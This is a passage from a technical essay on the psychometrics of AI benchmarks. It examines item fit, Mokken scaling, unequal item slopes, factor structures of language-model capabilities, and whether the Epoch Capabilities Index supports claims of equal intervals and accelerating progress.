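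Outfit is this average over everyone who took the item. Infit gives more weight to people whose ability is close to the item's difficulty, so a few lucky guesses by weak candidates affect it less. Values well above 1 mean the answers are more erratic than the model predicts, and values well below 1 mean they are more regular. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates a university test, reports infit between 0.88 and 1.18 and outfit between 0.70 and 1.29. All of these are within the accepted range, but the paper notes that researchers define that range inconsistently.

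Neither statistic tests the intervals, because both depend on ability only through p, which is the same on the θ and e^θ scales. They test whether the items share a curve, but not very well. Perline and colleagues calculated a similar average for the parole items and got 0.91 overall, which suggests no problem. Individually, only one of the nine items looked too erratic.

The average fit values did not reveal the crossing curves because steep and flat items partly cancel out. The item on prior incarcerations, where success rose steeply with total score, had a value of 0.60, and the flatter item on drug history had 1.13. Responses to a steep item are more predictable than they would be under the Rasch model, and responses to a flat item are less predictable. Analysts usually worry mainly about values above 1, so they miss the steep items.

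A better check is to estimate each item's difficulty separately for people with low, middling and high scores. If the curves are parallel, the differences in difficulty between items should be the same in every group. Perline and colleagues divided the convicts into six groups and rejected this prediction for six of the nine items. A pass is informative only if the sample is large, because estimates from small groups are too noisy to reveal a difference.

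### Mokken scaling

Mokken scaling, which the political scientist Rob Mokken introduced in 1971, does not assume equal intervals. Its basic version requires only that the chance of success on each item never falls as ability rises. A stricter version also requires that the items' curves, which plot this chance against ability, do not cross.

The main statistic, H, compares how often test-takers pass a harder question but fail an easier one with how often they would if the questions were unrelated. Suppose 80 of 100 AI models pass an easy question and 40 pass a hard one. If the questions were unrelated, we would expect 8 models (20% × 40% of 100) to pass the hard one and fail the easy one. If only 2 do, H = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. An H of 1 means no such reversals occur, and an H of 0 means they occur as often as expected by chance.

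The conventional minimum for an item's scalability coefficient, H, is 0.30. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), which concerns a questionnaire on people's reliance on chatbots, reports values between 0.42 and 0.64. These values support ranking the respondents, but they do not show whether the gap between 10 and 20 points equals the gap between 20 and 30, because any order-preserving transformation of ability leaves H unchanged.

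AI researchers already use statistics of this type, but to find flawed benchmark questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions that strong models tend to fail and weak ones to pass. They examined nine benchmarks, each with results from 40 to 91 models, and had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where this method worked best, the experts judged 84% of these questions to be flawed. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, measured how well a rising curve of any shape can predict the results on one question from those on another. They chose this approach partly because it does not assume a particular item response model.

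Removing faulty questions should make rankings more reliable. But if an analyst keeps only the questions that agree with one another, a later test of the scale on the same data is easier to pass. The later test should use new questions, or at least models that the analyst didn't use to choose the questions.

### Equal slopes and rival curves on AI benchmarks

Most leaderboards rank models by the share of questions they answer correctly. Truong, Tu and colleagues prove that if this share contains all the information about a model's ability, and the answers are otherwise independent, the Rasch model must hold. The Rasch model gives all questions the same slope.

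Questions on AI benchmarks usually do not have equal slopes. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,067 usable questions in total. They rejected equal slopes on every benchmark, and the estimated slopes varied about tenfold. Some of this variation is noise, since each slope is estimated from fewer than 200 answers.

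Other data also favour unequal slopes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that unequal slopes, ranging from 0.27 to 8.11, fitted better even after a penalty for the extra parameters. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), unequal slopes fitted better on all 53 parts of the data, although the paper notes that this can be expected of a more flexible model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found the highest average slopes on subjects such as high school psychology and the lowest on mathematics.

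The paper on guardrails also reports that the abilities from the two versions of its model correlate at 0.977, and concludes that the rankings are robust. The correlation supports that conclusion, but two scales can correlate this highly and still differ in the gaps between abilities.

Unequal slopes rule out a simple additive scale for these questions, but the curves could still share a shape after shifting and stretching. An analyst could test this by fitting free-form curves and looking for a single rescaling of ability that gives them a common shape, or by comparing link functions to see which fits several benchmarks best.

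The AI studies include only a limited version of this comparison. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for careless errors. On AIC, a score that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters, the floor helped on one benchmark and the ceiling on none. But they kept the logistic curve between the floor and the ceiling in every version, so they did not test whether another curve would be better.

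Even a wider comparison finds only the best of the available curves, which may still fit poorly. For the parole items, the data-driven transformation gave abilities that correlated at 0.997 with those from the Rasch model, so the logistic curve was close to the best choice for an additive scale, although no additive scale fitted the data well.

### No cancellation test on AI data so far

No published study appears to have applied a double-cancellation test to AI benchmark results. Perrier proposes basing AI measurement on conditions such as double cancellation, but gives an interval-scale capability score only as a hypothetical example. Truong and Koyejo cover item fit and dimensionality in their textbook and criticize leaderboards for reporting scores without specifying the scale.

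There is at least evidence about the simpler condition of independence. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers overall, but OpenBuddy did better on the order of adjectives and Smaug on logical deduction. Two other models differed by only four answers on one task, but one was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

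If these differences are real, no single ranking of the models holds on every group of questions, and independence fails. But Luo and colleagues chose the pairs as illustrations, and 1,348 models form more than 900,000 pairs, so some striking reversals would occur by chance. The examples illustrate what a violation looks like but can't be used to estimate how common violations are.

A cancellation test on the same data set looks feasible, since it includes 1,348 models and 1,000 test-takers were sufficient in the simulation study. The main doubt is whether the models count as separate test-takers, because many public models are variants of a few originals and tend to make the same mistakes.

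### What a proper test on AI models would need

To test the equal-interval assumption, an analyst needs every model's result on every question, not just benchmark averages. Averages can depend on a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions, and missing scores may not be random if developers report only their better results.

Each model should also answer each question many times. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues followed standard practice by turning off the models' randomness and collecting one answer per model and question, which yields only a pass or a fail. Estimating a success rate near 50% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 625 answers for each model and question. Twenty models and twenty questions would therefore require 250,000 answers, which is feasible for short questions. The analyst could then compare success rates directly instead of grouping models by total score,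 a grouping that assumes the Rasch model in advance.

Some models answer so consistently that repeating a question gives a success rate of either 0% or 100%. For these models, researchers could replace each question with a family of equivalent ones, such as the same type of sum with different numbers. *Joint Estimation* instead uses the probability that a language model assigns to the correct answer. This makes a single run more informative, but that probability may differ from the model's success rate when it reasons before answering.

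The models should cover the whole range over which people want to compare gaps, and be close enough together for their results on different tasks to overlap. They should also come from different sources. Truong, Tu and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations to find faulty questions, and a test of intervals probably needs at least as much variety. The researcher should choose the questions and comparisons before seeing the results, because a large table always contains some triples that pass and some that fail.

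AI developers can also build a standard sequence from *checkpoints*, the many copies of a model saved during training, whose abilities usually differ only slightly. Suppose checkpoint 1 solves 50% of a medium task. The developers choose checkpoint 2 so that it solves 50% of a hard task, and checkpoint 3 so that it does as well on the hard task as checkpoint 2 does on the medium one. If an additive scale exists, the gain in ability from checkpoint 1 to 2 equals the gain from 2 to 3.

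The researcher then runs the test on a second pair of tasks, adjusting their difficulty until checkpoint 2 does as well on the harder task as checkpoint 1 does on the easier one. Checkpoint 3 should then do as well on the harder task as checkpoint 2 does on the easier one. A clear difference would mean that the gains are equal for one pair of tasks but unequal for the other. Nobody can run this test on people, because they cannot return to an earlier level of ability or forget questions they have already seen.

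The same procedure could help to choose the link function. If one step in the sequence raises success on a task from 50% to 73%, four steps raise it from 50% to 98.2% on a logistic curve and to 99.3% on a normal one. That is a difference between 18 and 7 expected failures in 1,000 attempts, so a few thousand attempts could distinguish the curves if the steps were accurate and the answer key had almost no errors.

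Checkpoints from a single training run share the same data and design, so they may improve on every task in a way that models from different developers do not. If a sequence of checkpoints passed the test, it would establish equal steps only for that run and those tasks. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other models and other kinds of task before using the scale to compare them.

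## Whether AI benchmark batteries measure one dimension

Every test of equal intervals assumes that a single ability lies behind the results. If a benchmark battery measures two abilities, a gap in a single score no longer corresponds to a definite difference in ability between models. For example, if the score is the average of ability in mathematics and ability in following instructions, a model with abilities of 2 and 0 gets the same score as a model with 1 and 1. If the best models gain 2 units a year in mathematics and 0.5 in following instructions, the score rises by 1.25 a year. With 80% of the weight on mathematics, it would rise by 1.7 a year, so the apparent speed of progress depends on the mix of benchmarks.

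A single dimension supports a common ranking of the models but does not make the intervals equal. The earlier benchmarks X, Y and Z all depended on one ability, yet two scales with very different gaps fitted them equally well.

The choice of link function can even change the number of factors. The next table gives success rates on two benchmarks with difficulties of −3 and 3. Success on both depends on a single ability, through logistic curves with a slope of 1.

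| Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 27% | 0.1% |
| −2 | 73% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 27% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73% |

The weak models differ mostly on the easy benchmark and the strong ones mostly on the hard one, so the two columns correlate at only 0.56. In a battery with several benchmarks of each kind, the easy ones would correlate almost perfectly with one another, and so would the hard ones. A linear factor analysis would then find two factors. Converting the percentages to log odds raises every correlation to 1 and leaves one factor.

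### Early studies

Ryan Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models in 2023, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. According to Kearns, they analysed 29 models with 410 million to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They extracted three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and the conventional minimum is 0.90.

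In 2024, Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Their general factor, which they called "artificial general ability", had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.98.

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 77 models and seven benchmarks. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three explained 96.7%. They extracted these components to predict how well stronger models would do on new tasks. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described benchmark scores as general capability plus a second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so a score based only on the first leaves out what set the Claude models apart.

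The 2026 analysis of 156 models, which found one factor explaining 75% of the variance, used ten newer benchmarks. Loadings on that factor ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than factors extracted from random numbers.

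The percentages in these studies are not strictly comparable, because principal components absorb some noise and the samples differ. But all five studies found that models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on the others, and all except the first, which was very small, found one dimension much larger than the rest.

### Six structures compared

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption of one dimension more directly in *AI Cartography*. They analysed almost 88 million answers that 4,287 models gave to questions in the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. Fitting every question at once was not feasible, so they drew 400 random samples of questions and fitted six competing structures to each.

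| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus uncorrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

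RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations, and values up to 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. AUC measures how well the fitted structure predicts answers that were not used to fit it. It is the chance that the structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one.

Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure, in which each question depends on a general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers as well as any other and fitted better than the simpler ones in every sample. A single factor left much unexplained. But none of the six structures reached the conventional minimum for the comparative fit index (CFI), and all underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate.

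Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between the benchmarks to see how much of the fit came from the benchmarks themselves. The bifactor structure's average CFI fell only from 0.84 to 0.80 (the table gives the median, which differs slightly from the first figure). Much of its good fit therefore came from its flexibility. Bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and nobody has yet established whether they do so for language models.

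Most of the benchmarks measure little reliably beyond the general factor. The general factor had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 would mean no error. The specific factors for instruction following and mathematics had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, but the other four were between 0.25 and 0.29.

### Local dependence

Factor models assume *local independence*, which means that if we know a model's abilities, its success on one question gives no further information about its success on another. For two questions,

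P(both right | η) = P(first right | η) × P(second right | η)

Benchmark questions are locally dependent when their results remain correlated after we allow for the ability being measured. This can happen because two questions are nearly the same or because models differ in something the analysis leaves out. For example, two models may be equally good at mathematics, but one often writes its answers in a format that the marking program rejects. That model will fail many questions for this reason, so results on those questions will be correlated even after we allow for mathematical ability.

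This makes a score look more precise than it is. If the residuals of 100 equally informative questions are uncorrelated, averaging reduces their variance to a hundredth. If each pair of residuals has a correlation of 0.1, the variance is

(1 + 99 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.109

of its original size, so the 100 questions are worth only about nine independent ones.

Local dependence also changes what the factor represents. Questions with loadings of 0.6 should correlate at 0.36. If their residuals also correlate at 0.1 because the questions share an answer format, their correlation becomes 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.42, and a one-factor analysis estimates the loadings at 0.65. The factor then includes the ability to use the right format, so a developer who fixes a model's formatting will appear to have increased its capability.

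Hardy and colleagues tested whether questions share something besides the fitted factors. For pairs of questions, they calculated how much the fit would improve if the residuals were allowed to correlate. Some correlations between residuals persisted across samples of questions under every structure. This shows that the questions do share something else, but the test can't identify what it is.

### Contributors and the two reliabilities

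The same study split the variance of the leaderboard scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%. The contributor accounted for about 9%, compared with 4% for the model's architecture and 2% for how it was tuned and deployed. The study defined the contributor as the account that uploaded the model, combined with whether the model and its base model were still available.

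Differences in difficulty affect all models alike, and excluding them raises the contributor's share to about 15%. Some contributors probably produce better models because they have better training data or methods, so this share is not ordinary measurement error. It does complicate comparisons between architectures, because a gap between two of them may be due to the people who tuned the models rather than to the architectures themselves.

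Hardy and colleagues also asked how consistently scores rise with model size. They calculated two reliabilities, both of the form

reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of the slopes)

where the slope is the gain from a tenfold increase in parameters. For the leaderboard scores, the reliability was 0.53. The slope varied so much between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and methods of tuning that its standard deviation was 94% of its average. If the slopes followed a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative, meaning that larger models did worse. For the general factor, after controls for contributor and tuning, the reliability was 0.97, which implies a standard deviation of only 18% of the average.

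Much of the variation behind the 0.53 comes from differences between benchmarks, which the general factor leaves out by design. The 0.97 mainly reflects how little the slope changed when the analysts drew different questions. The two figures therefore don't show that factor scores are almost twice as reliable as leaderboard scores.

A stable slope does not establish equal intervals either. The general factor rose by 1.05 units for each tenfold increase in size, but on the e^θ scale the same trend would be an equally regular 2.9-fold rise.

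The choice between raw scores and the general factor matters most at the top of the ranking. Hardy and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the leaderboard and their general factor. When models were ranked by the general factor, about 90% of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from its top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Is the general factor just model size?

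Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so methods designed for human tests do not account for model size. Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size, and size explained a quarter of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

To separate the two, Kearns built a "structured capabilities model" in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores:

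capability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

The weight w varies by capability. The remainder covers whatever makes a language model better or worse than its size would predict. Scores depend on the capabilities through a logistic curve with a floor for guessing, plus an error specific to each task. Kearns fitted this model to 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and compared it with versions that left out size or replaced the curve with a straight line.

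A linear factor analysis without size found one factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. In the structured model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%, and Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory. But the logistic version without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor disappeared because the model used a curve instead of a line, as in the example of the easy and hard benchmarks, and not because it adjusted for size. The split may also depend on how the analysis rotates the factors.

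Other results from the same thesis suggest that size explains only part of what the tasks have in common. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest dimension's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%, still far more than any other dimension's.

The measures of fit give conflicting results for the structured model. Adding size to the logistic version improved AIC, which penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743. But CFI worsened slightly, from 0.984 to 0.978, as did RMSEA, from 0.062 to 0.068. We would expect AIC to improve if size helps to predict scores at all, so the improvement does not show that the factor is merely a proxy for size.

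Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time. Each method estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, fitted their relationship to the missing task using the weakest 80% of results, and predicted the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events. The much larger error for size alone matters more, because it means results on other tasks contain a lot of information that size does not.

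If larger models are more capable, any good measure of capability will correlate with size, so such a correlation would not disqualify the factor. Showing that the factor is only a proxy for size would require finding that models of the same size do not differ on it consistently, and the remaining correlation of 0.48 suggests that they do.

### Positive correlations without a general ability

Model size is at least a common cause. Positive correlations can also arise without a single cause, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. His explanation, later known as the sampling theory, was that the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random selection of them.

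The earlier example of mathematics, coding and science works equally well on this theory. Let there be 1,000 unrelated skills, all equally variable, and let each benchmark score be the sum of the skills it uses. Mathematics uses 810 of them, coding 640 and science 490. If the selections are random, mathematics and coding share about 0.81 × 0.64 × 1,000 = 518 skills, and their correlation is

518 / √(810 × 640) = 0.72

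The other two correlations are 0.63 and 0.56, as before. A factor analyst would again find one factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which are the square roots of the shares of the 1,000 skills that the benchmarks use. A history benchmark that used 360 of the skills would have a loading of 0.6 and would also pass the four-benchmark test. The factor is the total of the 1,000 skills, and the example contains no general ability.

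The total may still be useful for ranking models or predicting their results. But one model may lead another by one unit because of its programming skills, while a third leads a fourth by one unit because of its knowledge of chemistry. Whether those leads are equal depends on how finely we divide programming and chemistry into skills.

*Mutualism*, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by development. Abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow, as a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn history and reading history enlarges the vocabulary. In a simple version with three abilities, each one settles at its own independent potential K plus a fifth of the level of each of the others:

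x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₃

Solving the three equations gives x₁ proportional to 4K₁ + K₂ + K₃, with matching results for x₂ and x₃. If the potentials have equal variance, every pair of abilities then has a correlation of 9/18 = 0.5, even though the potentials are uncorrelated.

Both theories are plausible for language models. Most benchmarks require a model to read English, keep track of several facts and carry out instructions, so they test many of the same skills. Training on code might also improve reasoning in other subjects. None of the factor studies of AI can rule out these explanations, because they fit only the correlations, and all three accounts can produce the same correlations.

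Experiments could distinguish these explanations more easily in AI than in people. A developer could give one copy of a model extra training in a narrow skill and compare it with an unchanged copy. If benchmarks merely share skills, only those that use the trained skill should improve, whereas if abilities help one another, the gains should spread to other benchmarks as training continues.

The leaderboard data hint that training does not raise or lower all abilities together. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, models set up to use a chat template, a standard layout for conversations, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to instruction following. They scored 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories, and slightly lower on the general factor. The analysis compared existing models, so the template may not be the cause of these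 differences.

### Copies of the same model

Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, made by training a finished model a little further. Others are merges of existing models, or copies stored at lower numerical precision. These models tend to share the strengths and mistakes of the models they came from, so a hundred of them provide far less evidence than a hundred models developed independently.

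The loss can be severe. Consider 500 models made up of 100 versions of each of five base models, with a correlation of 0.9 between versions of the same base. For estimating an average, they are worth only

500 / (1 + 99 × 0.9) = 5.5

independent models. A formula that treats them as 500 separate cases will report far too small a margin of error.

Including many versions of the same base model can also create factors. If a popular base model is good at mathematics and bad at following instructions, a hundred versions of it will lower the correlation between benchmarks of those two skills. The analyst may then infer two separate abilities from a pattern caused by one model family's unusual training history.

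Ilić and Gignac dealt with this by removing models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the models and links those in the same family. It gives each family a latent variable for how efficiently the family turns resources into ability, and treats each model's abilities as the sum of that variable and the effects of the model's size and training data. Its proof that the estimates become accurate requires the number of families to grow, not just the number of models in existing families.

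### The choice of models and benchmarks

A wide range of models makes one factor look dominant. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, mathematics and coding have a correlation of 0.72 across all the models. If we keep only a group of similar models, among which the general factor has a tenth of its former variance, the correlation falls to

(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) / √((0.081 + 0.19) × (0.064 + 0.36)) = 0.21

A table that runs from small, old models to the latest large ones may yield one strong factor, while a table of only the leading models may yield several weak ones, even with the same benchmarks. This is because the differences between the leading models come mainly from the residuals. People who use a capability score to compare this year's best models are comparing models within the narrower group, even if the analyst justified the score with data from the wider one.

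The choice of benchmarks matters as much. Kearns's parallel analysis found five factors within BIG-Bench Hard, which the leaderboard reports as a single benchmark, whereas the 2026 analysis of ten separate benchmarks found only one. Part of the difference is due to sample size. With 4,395 models instead of 156, Kearns could distinguish much smaller factors from chance. But BIG-Bench Hard's 19 narrow tasks also give small groups of related skills more opportunity to form a factor than ten broad benchmarks do.

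Adding an unfamiliar kind of test can have a similar effect. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* also tested models on Raven's matrices, where the test-taker works out the missing figure in a grid of patterns. When ten models received these puzzles as images, their scores correlated only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish a separate factor, but a battery with several such tests might well need one.

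## The Epoch Capabilities Index and claims that progress has sped up

Epoch AI calculates the ECI on the assumption that a single number can describe each AI model's capability. Its researchers admit that this is a simplification, but they use the scores not only to rank models but also to measure how fast the best score rises. They conclude that progress almost doubled in speed in 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now uses its own version of the index to assess whether AI is speeding up its research.

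### How Epoch builds the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, designed the method to compare models released years apart. A single benchmark rarely allows this, because old models score near 0% on new benchmarks and new models score near 100% on old ones. But models that have taken several benchmarks can connect them, through the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

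Here σ (sigma) is the logistic curve, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. This is the item response model with unequal slopes, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 80% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They used least squares to fit a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, 255 numbers in total. They set two of these by convention, giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That left about five scores for each number they had to estimate.

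On this original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The same two models score 130 and 150 on the public index, so one original unit equals about 24 points. This affine transformation doesn't affect comparisons of gaps.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version of the index, which uses a Bayesian fit. The fit produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, rather than one best value. For each model, Epoch publishes the average of the plausible capability values with a 90% interval. The fit starts by assuming that benchmarks have similar slopes, so a benchmark with little data gets a slope close to the typical one. It also assumes that scores vary less near the extremes. If the standard deviation on a benchmark is 10 percentage points for an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Very high and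 very low scores therefore have more influence than in the original fit.

### Is the scale linear?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that "the ECI scale is linear" and that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that "relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress".

If the logistic curve is right, every ten-point increase in a model's index score multiplies its odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but the factor differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives expected scores for WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

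| ECI of the AI model | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Ten ECI points multiply the predicted odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. The two curves cross at an ECI of 145.4, so ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 but easier for a model at 150. This reversal violates independence, the simplest condition of conjoint measurement, so no additive scale can reproduce the ECI's predictions.

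Curves with unequal slopes can still determine the intervals if they all have the same shape after shifting and stretching. The claim of linearity therefore depends on every benchmark following a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues chose this curve mainly for simplicity and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape as developers use more computation. They acknowledge that it fits some benchmarks imperfectly because of lucky guesses and errors in answer keys.

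"Impressive" suggests something beyond the odds of success, such as the effort a gain requires. The founding paper contains a rough test of this, because it estimates how capability rises with training computation within three families of Meta's Llama models. Converted to the public scale, a 10-point gain took about 10 times as much computation in the first Llama family, 8 times in Llama 2 and over 30 times in Llama 3.1. These figures would match if equal gains always took the same multiple of computation. But each estimate is based on only four models, and Ho and colleagues distrust the last one, so the mismatch is weak evidence against equal intervals.

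Scores in the lower part of the scale are also imprecise. In a table of scores for models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI gives a small Qwen coding model a score of 100, with an interval from 71 to 110, while Claude Haiku 4.5 has a score of 140, with an interval from 136 to 142. Even on a perfect interval scale, it would be hard to tell from such data whether two models near 100 are really 10 points apart.

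### Two curves that fit almost equally well

Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped-linear curve, on which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat outside that range. The two curves explained almost the same share of the variation in scores (R² was 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped-linear one), and a typical prediction from either was wrong by about 10 percentage points. The clipped-linear curve had a slightly smaller error, but the logistic curve did better by 18 points on AIC, which penalises extra parameters. This comparison gives little reason to prefer one curve over the other.

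The two curves can still imply very different intervals, as Lord's argument about the link function would suggest. A rise from 88% to 95% represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, but less than a third of that gain on the clipped-linear one.

The effect on the index may be much smaller, because a model that scores 95% on an old benchmark may score 50% on a newer one, and the two curves are similar in the middle of the range. The difference should matter most for the strongest models, which have few harder benchmarks, and for the weakest, which have few easier ones. Ho and colleagues also note that scores on the newest benchmarks are mostly low, on the flat part of the curve, and that the difficulties of these benchmarks are probably overestimated.

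Ho and colleagues compared how well the two curves fit, but not the capability scores they produce. Comparing those scores, including how fast the best score rises under each curve, would show whether the choice of curve matters for claims about speed. If the gaps between scores differed much from one curve to the other, those claims would depend on a choice that the data do not settle.

The two versions could agree even if the intervals are unequal. Both use symmetric curves and assume that every benchmark has the same shape of curve. If newer benchmarks contain tasks with many steps, they may have asymmetric curves that neither version describes. Both versions could then stretch the same part of the scale.

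### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues tested for a change of speed by fitting two connected straight lines to the capability scores of models that set a new record when they were released. The fitting program selected April 2024 as the date where the lines meet. The best score rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards. The ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, or *slope ratio*, was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration. With earlier data included, the ratio was about 1.7.

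Ho and colleagues also tested the procedure on simulated data. When the rate of progress doubled, the procedure usually detected the change within two to three months. When the rate did not change, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If someone thinks an acceleration is as likely as not, a positive result should raise their confidence from 50% to only 72%, even assuming the procedure never misses a real one. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

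The simulations cover only false alarms due to noise. They are built on the assumption that C is the true scale, so they cannot reveal an acceleration that comes from the scale itself.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more careful case. It examined four measures of progress and compared eight types of trend, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, by testing how well each predicted later results from earlier ones.

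| Measure | Acceleration found? |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | Yes |
| An index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index based on WeirdML V2 | No |

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. For the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI got the same result with four different ways of preparing the data, but several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

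This greatly reduces the chance that the break is just noise, but comparing the trends still depends on the scale. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon because progress is then roughly linear. A straight line would not have fitted the time horizon in minutes.

### What happens to a slope ratio on another scale

A slope ratio stays the same under an affine transformation, but other order-preserving transformations can change it by any amount. Suppose the best model's capability rises from 1.60 to 1.95 in one year and to 2.64 in the next, gains of 0.35 and 0.69 that match the two rates in the founding paper.

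| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Second gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original capability C | 1.60 | 1.95 | 2.64 | 2.0 |
| Public index | 125.0 | 133.3 | 149.8 | 2.0 |
| Time horizon in minutes | 3.8 | 13.7 | 174 | 16 |
| 1 − e^(−2C) | 0.959 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.7 |

The third row uses the founding paper's conversion, exp(3.69C − 4.58). On that scale, gains of 0.35 in C in both years would give a ratio of 3.6, so steady progress in C looks like an acceleration. On the scale in the last row, which has a maximum of 1, progress across the same models slows down.

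We can also remove the acceleration exactly by making each point above the level reached in April 2024 worth about half as much. The curve of every benchmark that spans this level would become about twice as steep above it. This bend would come at a score of 20% on a hard benchmark and 80% on an easy one, so the curves would no longer share a shape. That could in principle justify preferring the original scale, but the bend would be hard to detect with errors of 10 percentage points and a table that is 80% empty.

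### Steeper benchmarks as another explanation

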